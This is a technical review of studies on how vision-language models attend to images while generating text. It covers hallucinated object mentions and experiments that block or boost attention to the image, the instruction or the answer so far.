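Yang and colleagues identified hallucinated mentions with CHAIR, a program that looks for 80 kinds of object in a description and checks them against the photograph's labels and human-written captions. In all eight models, hallucinated mentions came later than grounded ones in the same description, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length, or about 10 to 44 tokens in a 200-token description.

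Hallucinated mentions can come later than correct ones without coming late in the description. In LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, fewer than half of them fell in the second half. CHAIR may also exaggerate the delay somewhat, because it counts a correct mention of an unlabelled object as a hallucination. Models tend to start with the main objects and move on to small details, which human labellers are most likely to have missed.

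Hallucinated mentions also had lower image attention, by 0.1% to 9.7%. The table above implies larger gaps, of 5% to 21%, which may be due to how the mentions were selected. The table covers 1,694 hallucinated mentions and 3,419 grounded ones, but the models' average hallucination rate of about 10% would imply about 15,000 grounded mentions, so the 3,419 look like a subset. If that subset overrepresents mentions near the start of the descriptions, it would widen the gap.

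It is tempting to conclude that the models invent objects because they attend too little to the image. But as with the relevancy scores that Fazli and colleagues compared, position alone could produce a gap. In this invented case, grounded and hallucinated mentions get exactly the same attention in each half:

| | First half | Second half | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 80 mentions at 0.16 | 40 mentions at 0.10 | 0.140 |
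| Hallucinated | 10 mentions at 0.16 | 30 mentions at 0.10 | 0.115 |

Overall, the hallucinated mentions have 18% less image attention, and all of the difference comes from where they are. To remove it, the researcher compares the two kinds within each bin and then averages the differences:

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\left(\bar{S}_b^{\text{grounded}} - \bar{S}_b^{\text{hallucinated}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{S}_b$ is the mean image share of one kind of mention in bin $b$, and $w_b$ is the fraction of hallucinated mentions in that bin. In the example, $\Delta$ is zero. Bins that contain only one kind of mention have to be left out, and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. The bins also need to be fairly narrow, because image share can still vary with position within a wide bin.

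A rough calculation suggests that position could account for between a fifth and four fifths of the average 2.2-point gap in image attention between grounded and hallucinated mentions in the real data. Averaged over the eight models, the image's share of attention drops from 17.9% in the early steps to 13.8% in the late ones. If early means the first half and the decline is linear, the share falls by about 0.08 points for each percentage point of the response. A delay of 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points would then lower the image's share by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Narrowing this estimate would require comparing mentions at matched positions.

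The table also shows that hallucinated mentions get more image attention than ordinary tokens in the same halves of the description. Their average share is 17.8%, compared with the roughly 15.5% expected if they got only as much as those tokens, and the difference is in the same direction in each of the eight models. So a hallucinated "handbag" gets less image attention than a real one but more than the average word around it. This fits the finding that attention to the image rises at words that name what is in it, and apparently it also rises when the named thing isn't there. A study that compares hallucinated mentions with all other tokens, rather than with other object names, could therefore miss the gap between hallucinated and real mentions or even find the opposite.

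Responses matched for position can still differ in other ways. Small, blurred or partly hidden objects may attract less attention and also be easier to get wrong. In that case, low attention and hallucination would occur together at every position, and raising the attention might not reduce hallucination.

### Repeated peaks on a falling average

Average attention to the image can decline even if attention repeatedly returns to it within individual responses. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) plots a single response from Qwen2.5-VL-7B alongside averages over four benchmarks. The averages rise briefly and then decline, while the single response has short, separate peaks where attention lands on the relevant part of the picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can find the relevant visual information but doesn't keep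 attending to it. It's unclear from one example how common such peaks are.

Suppose that in a 200-token response, the image's share declines steadily from 0.30 to 0.10, apart from five peaks of two tokens each that add 0.15. If the peaks come at unrelated positions in different responses, they raise the average curve by less than 0.01 everywhere, which makes them almost invisible. In the charts that Gupta and colleagues used, the second question came at a known point, so the second peak still appeared in the average.

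Late peaks still look small after subtracting one overall baseline. In this example, the baseline is about 0.21 and a peak near the end reaches about 0.25, a difference of only about 0.04. But the average at that position is about 0.11, so the peak is more than twice the average there. Using the average of other responses at the same position as the baseline makes early and late peaks easier to compare.

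The average at each position gives a baseline for counting peaks, such as steps where the image's share of attention is at least 1.5 times that average. A ratio works better than a fixed difference because dilution shrinks the peaks too, so a fixed difference would miss more of them towards the end of the response. If peaks become rarer, the model is returning to the image less often. If they stay as frequent while the average falls, much of the decline may come from the words between peaks, many of which don't need the image.

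Wang and colleagues also measured the ratio of late to early attention to the image within a response, which was 0.680 for correct answers and 0.532 for incorrect ones. Length could produce part of that difference, as position does for hallucinated mentions. If the incorrect answers were longer, their late steps had more text competing with the image, and the ratio would be lower even if the model attended to the image just as often. Comparing correct and incorrect answers of similar length would test this.

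## Testing the measure by cutting off parts of the context

Attention to the image rises when a model names the fruit. To test whether the model needs that attention, a researcher can block it at that step and see what the model writes. The same test works for any chunk of the context at any step. The result depends on which tokens lose access to the chunk, how the software removes the attention, and whether the block is applied at the right word.

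### Lazy and total blocking

Gupta and colleagues distinguish two ways to cut off a chunk. Lazy blocking stops only the current token from attending to it, in every layer and head. When the model is about to write "strawberry", the input token "is" can no longer attend to the photograph, but the tokens in between still can. One of these, "fruit", may take in information about the strawberry in an early layer, and "is" can then get it from "fruit" in a later layer.

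Total blocking closes that route by stopping every token after the chunk from attending to it. For a chunk that starts at $s_k$ and ends just before $e_k$, and for each $j$ in that chunk,

$$\text{lazy: } A_t[l,h,t,j] = 0 \qquad \text{total: } A_t[l,h,i,j] = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ from } e_k \text{ to } t$$

Total blocking takes more computation. The KV cache holds keys and values for "fruit" that the model computed while the photograph was visible, so the software has to recompute the keys and values for every token after the image with the image masked. A researcher who applies the mask for total blocking but keeps the old cache has only done lazy blocking.

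LLaVA-OneVision places the sum and the instruction after the photograph, so both can carry information about the photograph. In Qwen2.5-VL, only a few control tokens and the answer generated so far can carry that information.

Some experiments cut off a chunk for one step and others for the rest of the response:

| Cut | Tokens that lose access to the image | What can still supply information about it |
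|---|---|---|
| Lazy, one step | The current token | Later prompt tokens, the answer so far, and the image itself from the next step |
| Total, one step | Every token after the image | The words already written, and the image itself from the next step |
| Deletion from the cache | The current token and all later ones | Prompt tokens and answer tokens computed before the deletion |

Even total blocking can't remove what the response already says. If the model has written "strawberry", later tokens can use that word without any access to the photograph.

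### Zeroing after the softmax or masking before it

The formulas above set attention weights to zero after the softmax has computed them. The alternative is to mask the chunk first, by setting its scores to minus infinity, so that the softmax divides all the attention among the other tokens. In the invented example used earlier to define the attention share, cutting off the image changes the first head's weights like this:

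| | First marker | Image | Sum | Answer so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Zeroing after the softmax | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Masking before the softmax | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Zeroing removes the image's contribution and leaves the others unchanged, but the weights then sum to 0.50, which never happens in normal use. Masking keeps the sum at one by dividing each remaining weight by one minus the blocked chunk's share of that head's attention, which here doubles each remaining weight. If the model then names something from the maths problem, the extra attention to the problem may be part of the reason.

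Neither method is clearly better. If both give the same result, it was probably caused by the loss of the chunk and not by a side effect of the method. Deleting tokens from the cache has the same effect as masking them before the softmax at every later step, because in both cases they no longer contribute to the denominator.

### Making the cut at the right word

A block has to begin before the model writes the word it should affect, so Gupta and colleagues use the input token as a trigger. When the input is "is", they expect the fruit's name next and block the image for that step. When the input is a full stop, they expect the second task to begin and block the instruction. To block the image during the introduction, they keep it blocked until the input is "is". They also suggest limiting the trigger to a range of steps, such as 4 to 8, because "is" appears again before the sum's answer.

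The trigger sometimes misses all or part of the word it should cover. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes "is an apple", the block affects "an", and the model has access to the photograph again when it writes "apple". When Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes "peaches" as "pe" and "aches", the block covers only the first part. Missing the whole word makes the image seem less necessary than it is.

Generating each response twice would be more accurate. In the first run, the model answers normally, and the researcher finds the fruit's name in the finished text. In the second run, the researcher supplies the same words up to the name and applies the block to every token of the name. This would also work for free-form descriptions, where no single word reliably comes before an object's name.

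### How information about the image gets around a cut

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. The text prompt was little more than "describe the image". Its tokens made up less than 5% of the context but received over 60% of the attention. To test whether those tokens held information about the photograph, the researchers blocked every generated token from attending to the image in all layers.

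The model could still roughly describe the pictures. It recognised a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. It recognised a person in sunglasses but described a Marine's white cap as black. A language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original, and the average F1 score was 0.4. A perfect match would score 1, but because the judging was inconsistent, scores only reached about 0.8 even when a cut hardly affected the description. Since the generated tokens had no direct access to the image, the information must have reached them through the prompt's text.

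Kaduri and colleagues then did the opposite, stopping the prompt's text from attending to the image but leaving the generated tokens free to do so. The F1 score fell to zero, and the model responded with an apology that it couldn't describe images. They conclude that the text tokens play an essential role in representing the image. The zero score probably exaggerates that role. The first word of a response is predicted from the last token of the prompt, which was also cut off from the image, so the model began its answer without access to the image. Once it had written "I'm sorry", it was likely to continue the apology even though the later tokens could attend to the image.

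In a further test of how much the text tokens hold, Kaduri and colleagues kept only the stored text tokens from the prompt "describe the image" and used them to answer yes-or-no questions about the same picture. The model averaged 61% correct, compared with 85% with the full image and 50% for guessing. It got 73.5% of the questions about scenes right, but only 46.7% of those about colour. The text tokens therefore seem to carry a summary of the picture and few details.

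In some models a single token carries most of the summary. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text from the start and can generate both. They zeroed the attention from text tokens either to the end-of-image marker or to all the image tokens before it. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

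| Model | No cut | End-of-image marker cut off | Image tokens cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Cutting off one marker lowered Chameleon's performance more than cutting off the whole image. The same was true of Emu3 in captioning, but not on these questions. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which builds on an existing language model, cutting off the marker had no effect.

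Serra and colleagues also replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a photograph of a different animal. Chameleon then favoured the second animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B showed no measurable change. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damaging a model can make its answers worse but is unlikely to make it name that particular animal.

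LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score of zero without the image also calls for some caution, because VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed should score well above zero. The cut apparently kept the model from giving normal answers at all, as with InternVL2's apologies, so we can't tell from the score how much of the damage came from missing visual information.

For short answers, most of the image information seems to reach the final position through the question. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used questions that LLaVA models had mostly answered correctly. They masked attention in one window of nine layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct word. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question from attending to the image in the earliest layers lowered the probability by about 60% on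 average. A second, smaller drop appeared around layer 10. Stopping the final position from attending directly to the image had little effect for most question types, though this may partly be because layers outside the masked window compensated.

Those answers were a word or a short phrase. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended the method to descriptions and written reasoning. They kept the original response fixed and measured how probable its tokens were with and without the mask. If $p$ is the product of the token probabilities without the mask, $\hat{p}$ the product with it, and $L$ the number of tokens, the effect is

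$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100$$

Taking the $L$-th root makes responses of different lengths comparable. The ChartQA answers averaged 125 tokens. If a mask lowered the probability of every token in an answer of that length by 5%, the probability of the whole answer would fall by 99.8%, but $\Delta$ would be −5%.

Saporita and colleagues found that captions drew directly on the image even after the model had combined it with the text. In written reasoning about charts, the image contributed throughout, but the final answer came mainly from the reasoning already written. The model's own words can therefore carry information as well as the prompt's tokens, which adds a route to those in the 2024 experiments. Information flow varied between tasks and between the three models tested, including one that receives the image through separate attention layers.

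The root can also hide an effect on a single word. If a mask lowers one token's probability by 90% and leaves the other 124 unchanged, $\Delta$ is only −1.8%. They also analysed individual words, which avoids this problem. Because the response is fixed, the method can't show whether the model would have recovered, refused or named something else.

### Cutting off the image at the fruit's name

Gupta and colleagues let the model continue writing after the cut. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which it named the right fruit:

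| Image blocked | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit name, lazy | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit name, total | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During the introduction, total | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Completely blocking the image chunk at the name lowered accuracy by 27 to 50 percentage points. Blocking it for several steps during the introduction did no harm. The introduction is a useful control because it used the same chunk and the same method, so the damage at the name can't come from blocking the image as such.

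Those two parts of the response differ much less in attention to the image than in the effect of blocking it. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the image's share of attention is only 6.1 percentage points higher at the name than in the introduction, but blocking the image lowers accuracy by 50 points at the name and has no effect on accuracy in the introduction. The peak in attention correctly shows when the model needs the image, but its height is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

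The introduction may still carry information about the fruit despite the harmless result, because the photograph was available again when the model wrote the name and could replace anything the introduction lacked. The gap between lazy and total blocking is a better test. In both 7B models, total blocking lowered the score by about 18 points more than lazy blocking did, so other tokens must have supplied some of the information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, those tokens can only have been the few that follow the image.

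The smallest model scored lower under lazy blocking than under total blocking, although the extra routes should have helped it. Gupta and colleagues report that under lazy blocking the model more often denied the fruit or borrowed words from the sum. These answers account for the lower score, but it's unclear why partial access to the image would cause more of them than no access.

### What the models write without the image

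Gupta and colleagues found four kinds of response when they blocked the image at the fruit's name:

- Guessing from language habits. The model names a common fruit, usually an apple or a banana.
- Leakage from the text. It takes a noun from the maths problem. After a problem about pets, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B called the fruit "cats", and after another it answered "exit C".
- Denial. It claims that the question doesn't apply or that there is no image.
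- Recovery. It starts wrongly and corrects itself once the photograph is available again, as in "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

Their confusion matrices give rough frequencies. Recovery has no category of its own, so those responses are spread over the others.

| Response | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right fruit | 31% | 15% | 55% | 38% |
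| Wrong fruit from the list | 11% | 71% | 22% | 9% |
| Denial | 1% | 1% | 14% | 44% |
| Leakage | 46% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Other | 11% | 4% | 6% | 3% |

The right answers in the two LLaVA-OneVision columns match the accuracy under total blocking. Those in the Qwen columns are higher than the reported 37.3% and 28.5%, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the Qwen columns are less certain.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly guesses. It answered "banana" for 62% of the photographs, although only 8% show bananas. If it had named each fruit as often as it did, but regardless of the photograph, it would have been right about 8% of the time. It was right 15% of the time, so guessing accounts for about half of its remaining accuracy.

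The remaining answers suggest that some information about the photograph still got through. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "strawberry" 19 times and was right 18 times. The 0.5B model gave that answer 69 times and was right every time. Language habits can't explain this accuracy, because a model with no visual information would also say "strawberry" for some apples and grapes. The model may have written an article before the name, so that the block fell on the wrong word, or it may have corrected itself later. The block may also have been incomplete. These counts leave some doubt about whether the block always covered the step that mattered, although Gupta and colleagues describe the model as completely unaware of the image at the blocked step.

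A single accuracy figure would hide the differences between the models. Without the image, LLaVA-OneVision-7B confidently names bananas, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B often responds that something is missing. If a model denied that there was an image whenever the image was blocked, its accuracy would fall to zero without it hallucinating anything. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's training taught it to respond with denials, but acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause.

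### Cutting off the instruction and the answer so far

When Gupta and colleagues blocked the instruction at the full stop after the fruit's name, the models almost always stopped there, even though they could still attend to the sum. The share of responses that went on to answer the sum fell from 83.9% to 0.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 84.2% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

This confirms that the rise in attention to the instruction at the task change has a function. The effect is so complete partly because generation ends once the model writes the end-of-text marker, so the model can't correct itself at the next step as it can after writing the wrong fruit. This makes the size of the effect hard to compare with that of blocking the image.

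Blocking a model's access to its answer so far, throughout the response, caused a different kind of failure. LLaVA-OneVision-7B repeated phrases such as "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit", and sometimes named the fruit correctly and then kept naming it. The table shows how often two of the models named any fruit, how often they named the right one, and how often they were right when they named one. The third figure for each model is the second divided by the first.

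| Total block | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: named | Right | Right if named | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: named | Right | Right if named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 64.9% | 69% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 69% |
| Answer so far, throughout | 25.9% | 16.3% | 63% | 67.5% | 47.4% | 70% |
| Instruction, at the task change | 100% | 70.7% | 71% | 99.8% | 66.3% | 66% |
| First marker, throughout | 100% | 71.1% | 71% | 99.9% | 67.0% | 67% |

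When a model managed to name a fruit without access to its own earlier words, it was about as accurate as usual. Blocking this access apparently made it lose its place in the sentence but did little harm to its ability to recognise the fruit. Neither model answered the sum in more than 3% of responses. The models therefore need to attend to the answer so far.

### Blocks that appear to help

Oddly, in the last two rows of the table, blocking the first marker, or the instruction at the task change, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fruit accuracy by about 6 points, as did blocking the image during the introduction.

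Most of the gain comes from more responses naming a fruit at all. Among the responses that did, accuracy was 69% without a block and 71% with the first marker blocked, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 938 photographs. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this accuracy was slightly lower with the marker blocked. Gupta and colleagues suggest that removing attention to passive chunks improves performance slightly, but the figures provide little evidence that the models recognised fruit any better.

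Blocking may not have raised the answer rate either. The instruction block starts after the full stop, when the model has normally already named the fruit, and it can't change words already generated. Yet the rate rose from 93.8% to 100%. The runs with and without blocks may have differed in some other way, such as the decoding settings or the scoring. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy is close to 71% under all three harmless blocks, so that may be its true baseline. If so, total blocking at the fruit's name lowered accuracy by 56 points instead of 50, and the main conclusion still holds.

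To test whether the procedure itself causes the improvement, the researcher could run a sham block, which uses the same code with an empty chunk so that every step runs but no attention changes. If fruit accuracy were still 71%, the improvement would come from the procedure.

With the first marker blocked, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on the sums rose from 3.8% to 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rose from 3.7% to 12.2%. A higher answer rate can't account for this, because accuracy also roughly tripled among the responses that gave an answer. Reading the responses might show whether the models calculated better or just had more room to write out their working within the 25-token limit.

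The first-marker result also depends on how the researcher makes the cut. The marker holds about 0.3 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention, and sinks of this kind tend to have value vectors close to zero. Zeroing the marker's weight after the softmax, as Gupta and colleagues' formula does, would then leave each head's output almost unchanged. Masking it before the softmax, or deleting it from the cache, would multiply all the other weights by about 1.43 (1/0.7). The second change could easily damage the generated text even if the first does not. So the result doesn't show that deleting the first token is safe, and it wouldn't contradict a study in which deleting sinks ruined the text.

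### Deleting the image partway through a response

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* tested whether models still need the image once they have started to reason. It deleted all image tokens from the cache, in every layer, after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens, and let the model finish. The remaining tokens kept their original positions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the eight models lost on average, with Qwen3-VL-32B's results on LogicVista in the last row:

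| Questions | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| LogicVista | 12.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| MMStar | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HallusionBench | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B only | 23.7 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The paper concludes that the models depend on the image mostly near the start, and it recommends deletion after about 200 tokens as a good compromise for most of these benchmarks. Most of the losses at that point are small. The clearest exception is Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, where accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0% with deletion after 200 tokens and was only 47.5% with deletion after 300.

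Deletion resembles lazy blocking at every later step. The cache keeps the question's tokens and the reasoning written so far, including any information they already carry from the image. A small loss therefore shows that the model no longer needs the image tokens themselves, though it may still need the information already taken from them. This fits Saporita and colleagues' finding that the final answer comes mainly from the written reasoning.

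Removing the image from the cache also prevents the model from checking it again to correct a mistake in its early description. Average accuracy doesn't show how often that matters. A better test would insert an error into the description, then compare how often the model corrects it with and without the image in the cache.

The paper also removed the image from only the upper layers, starting before the model generated its first word. Removing it from the last five layers usually made little difference, while removing it from the last 15 often did serious damage. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on WeMath fell from 74.3% to 53.9%. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B's responses grew from an average of 109 tokens to 268, and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Similarly, when Kaduri and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, its descriptions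 were nearly as good as the originals. Removing the image from late layers that attend little to it therefore seems to do little harm.

### When most responses end before the cut

Deletion after 200 tokens can't affect a response that ends after 109. The paper used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a response that ends before the deletion should be the same as in the ordinary run. The average loss is then

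$$\text{average loss} = f \times \text{loss among responses that reach the cut}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of responses that reach it. If only 5% of responses run past 200 tokens and deletion lowers their accuracy by 20 points, the average falls by a single point.

On HallusionBench, deleting the image after 300 tokens left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places for seven of the eight models. This would happen if hardly any responses were longer than 300 tokens, so the result gives almost no evidence about whether a model could do without the image in a longer response.

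The paper doesn't report $f$ directly, but its token reduction figures set a lower limit on it. For each response, the paper calculated the percentage of prompt tokens that deletion removed. It counted the reduction as zero for responses that ended before the cut or became longer than the original. Since no response can lose more than 100% of its prompt, the average reduction can't exceed the percentage of responses that reached the cut.

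For Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, the average reduction at 300 tokens was 28.2%, so at least 28.2% of the responses reached the cut. The overall loss of 4.0 points therefore corresponds to a loss of 4 to 14 points among those responses. That is large enough to matter, though it comes from the setting where deletion was most likely to show an effect. Where few responses reach the cut, the same loss among them would barely change the average.

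The prompts asked the models to "briefly describe" their thought process, which made short responses more likely. Other models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so deletion after 200 tokens would come near the start of their reasoning. These results can't show whether such models would attend to the image again later.

For videos, the paper acknowledges that many responses end before the later cuts, and it adds an earlier cut at 25 tokens. It concludes that deletion after 50 tokens doesn't reduce accuracy. That holds for some models, but on MVBench accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 52.5% to 48.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

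A fairer test would select the responses that extend past the cut when nothing is deleted, report how many there are, and compare each with its continuation after deletion. These long responses would probably come more often from hard questions, so their results wouldn't represent the whole benchmark. The cut could also come at a fixed fraction of each response, such as halfway, so that every response is affected.

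## Testing the measure by raising attention

Blocking attention to the photograph makes models name the wrong fruit. If a lack of attention also causes some of their ordinary mistakes, raising attention at the right step should correct those mistakes. Several methods of raising attention do improve answers, but each also changes something else that could explain the improvement.

### How boosting works

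Gupta and colleagues multiply the current token's attention to a chunk by a factor $\beta$, then rescale each head's weights so that they sum to one again. If the chunk's share was $\alpha$, its new share is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{(1-\alpha)+\beta\alpha}$$

In the spatial-conflict task, a caption misstates how the objects in a photograph are arranged. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the chunk's measured share was 0.0756 and the factor was 50, so the denominator is 0.9244 + 50 × 0.0756 = 4.7044. Each weight in the chunk is multiplied by 50/4.7044, or about 10.6, and every weight outside it shrinks to about a fifth of its original value. The chunk's share rises to 0.80. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a share of 0.0718 and a factor of 200, each weight in the chunk is multiplied by 13.1 and the chunk's share rises to 0.94.

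These figures are approximate because the rescaling happens separately in each head. Suppose one head gives the chunk 0.0012 of its attention and another gives it 0.15, which also average 0.0756. A factor of 50 raises their shares to 0.06 and 0.90. The new average is 0.48 rather than the formula's 0.80, and the effective factor is 6.3 rather than 10.6. Differences between heads always lower the average, so for given starting shares the formula's answer is an upper limit. The starting shares can also shift, since boosting in one layer changes the queries in the next.

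### The right source at the right word

Gupta and colleagues boosted the image at the first token of the relation in the photograph, and the caption at the first token of the caption's relation. For comparison, they also boosted the image at every step. All boosts applied to every layer and head. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Boost | Photograph's relation | Caption's relation | Both |
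|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 24.3 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| | Image throughout | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| | Right source, right word | 52.9 | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 31.3 | 63.9 | 28.5 |
| | Image throughout | 31.8 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| | Right source, right word | 39.6 | 84.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 55.7 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| | Image throughout | 29.0 | 30.7 | 16.1 |
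| | Right source, right word | 59.3 | 87.6 | 53.4 |

In one example, the caption wrongly places a pizza to the left of a bottle. LLaVA-OneVision-7B originally described the pizza as being on the left in both the image and the caption. With boosting, it described the pizza as being on the right in the image and on the left in the caption.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had no peak in image attention at the photograph's relation, gained 28.5 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already had one, gained only 2.7. We would expect this difference if the missing peak was lowering LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy. However, the smaller gain has no error bar and could be partly chance. Counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would help show whether it was.

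The factor was probably tuned on the test items. The sweep over factors used the same task, its best result for LLaVA-OneVision-7B is the 49.8% in the table, and Gupta and colleagues mention no separate set of items for choosing the factor. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because accuracy stayed within 1.1 points of that maximum for factors from 20 to 100, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it varied by less than a point between 30 and 400. This stability is less impressive than those ranges suggest, because the effective factor levels off. Going from 20 to 100 raises it only from 8.2 to 11.8, and it cannot exceed 1/0.0756, or 13.2, however large the factor.

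Boosting attention to the image at every step is a harsh comparison because it leaves the instruction, the caption and the answer so far with a fraction of their usual attention, and the model needs all three. A closer control would boost attention to the wrong source for a single step, such as to the caption when the model generates the word that depends on the image.

### What an improvement proves

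The gain for LLaVA-OneVision-7B proves that attention can control the output, since the answers changed while the model and prompt stayed the same, but it doesn't prove that too little attention to the image caused the original errors.

A model that copies the caption's relation into the first half of its answer is always wrong in this task. Boosting the image takes attention away from the caption, and that alone might stop the copying. The prompt also states that the two sources disagree, so "right" is a good guess whenever the caption contains "left". Mirroring the photograph and boosting again could separate these explanations. If the boosted model gets the relation from the picture, its "left" and "right" answers should swap.

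The boost is also far larger than any natural change. In Fruit-Math, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's image share was 0.061 higher at the fruit's name than in the introduction. Boosting multiplies the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by $\beta$, so raising a share of 0.0756 by 0.061 requires a $\beta$ of about 1.9, but the lowest value in the sweep was 20. To test whether a missing peak caused the errors, a researcher should raise the share only to the level it reaches when the model answers correctly.

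### Why boosting the whole image can backfire

Boosting a chunk multiplies the attention on all its tokens by the same factor. So if two sink tokens in a blank wall receive three quarters of a head's image attention, they still receive three quarters after the image is boosted.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, examined a different boost that makes this worse. The boost replaces each image token's score $a$, before the softmax, with $a + c|a|$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.5$, scores of 2 and 6 become 3 and 9, and the higher-scoring token's weight rises from about 55 to about 400 times the other's. Tokens that already had high attention gain the most, whether or not they are relevant.

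This boost made LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs more accurate about the objects they mentioned, but they left out more of the real objects. To find out why, Jung and colleagues took 3,000 descriptions and compared the pattern of attention over the image at each of the first 100 tokens with the pattern at each of the others. The patterns were much more alike with the boost, so attention was moving less around the image. Describing a whole scene presumably requires attention to move around it.

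Their own method boosts only image tokens whose attention has just risen relative to their recent average, so it doesn't boost a sink with constantly high attention. They report that this improved both accuracy and coverage, which suggests that where the extra attention goes matters as well as how much there is.

### Compressing the text instead

Another approach counters dilution by shrinking the text that competes with the image for attention. Yang and colleagues, whose measurements showed image attention falling over the course of a description, developed a method called IKOD that does this at each generation step. It leaves the image's keys and values unchanged and makes a compressed copy of the text entries after the image. To do this, it selects as anchors the 40% of text tokens that attended least to the image when the model processed them. It then groups every text token with its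 nearest anchor and averages the keys and values within each group, so 100 text entries become 40.

The model then predicts the next token twice, once from the full cache and once from the compressed copy. IKOD multiplies the second set of logits by a fixed weight and adds the result to the first. It considers only tokens whose probability in the full-cache prediction is at least a tenth of the most probable token's.

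Merging raises the image's share because of an inequality. Let $z_m$ be the score of text token $m$ before the softmax, and let $D$ be a group of such tokens. Averaging their keys averages their scores, so the merged entry adds the first of these quantities to the softmax denominator, where the separate tokens had added the last:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{m \in D} z_m\right) \le \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{m \in D}\exp(z_m) \le \sum_{m \in D}\exp(z_m)$$

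The first step follows from Jensen's inequality. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average can't exceed the average of the exponentials. The second step holds because an average of positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The denominator therefore shrinks while the image's terms stay the same.

Suppose the image's terms add up to 4, the unmerged text adds 2, and three other text tokens add 1, 2 and 4. The image's share is 4/13, or 0.31. Merging the three tokens into one entry that adds 2 raises the share to 4/8, or 0.50. Most of that rise comes from replacing three entries with one, since the share would still be 0.48 if the merged entry added the plain average of 1, 2 and 4.

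The proof assumes a fixed query, but in a real model the compressed text changes the queries from the second layer on. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the result on actual descriptions. The image's share of attention rose at 97.6% of steps in the second half and at 90.4% of the steps where a hallucinated mention began. Its average in the second half rose from 13.8% to 21.5%.

The table gives averages over their eight models. IKOD-A is a version that increases the weight of the second prediction when image attention has fallen further than usual for that response.

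| Measure | Ordinary decoding | IKOD | IKOD-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 10.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 36.9% | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| Real objects mentioned | 68.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Words per description | 153 | 171 | 158 |
| POPE, yes-or-no questions about objects (F1) | 87.0 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| MMBench, general questions (accuracy) | 68.9% | 64.8% | 67.1% |

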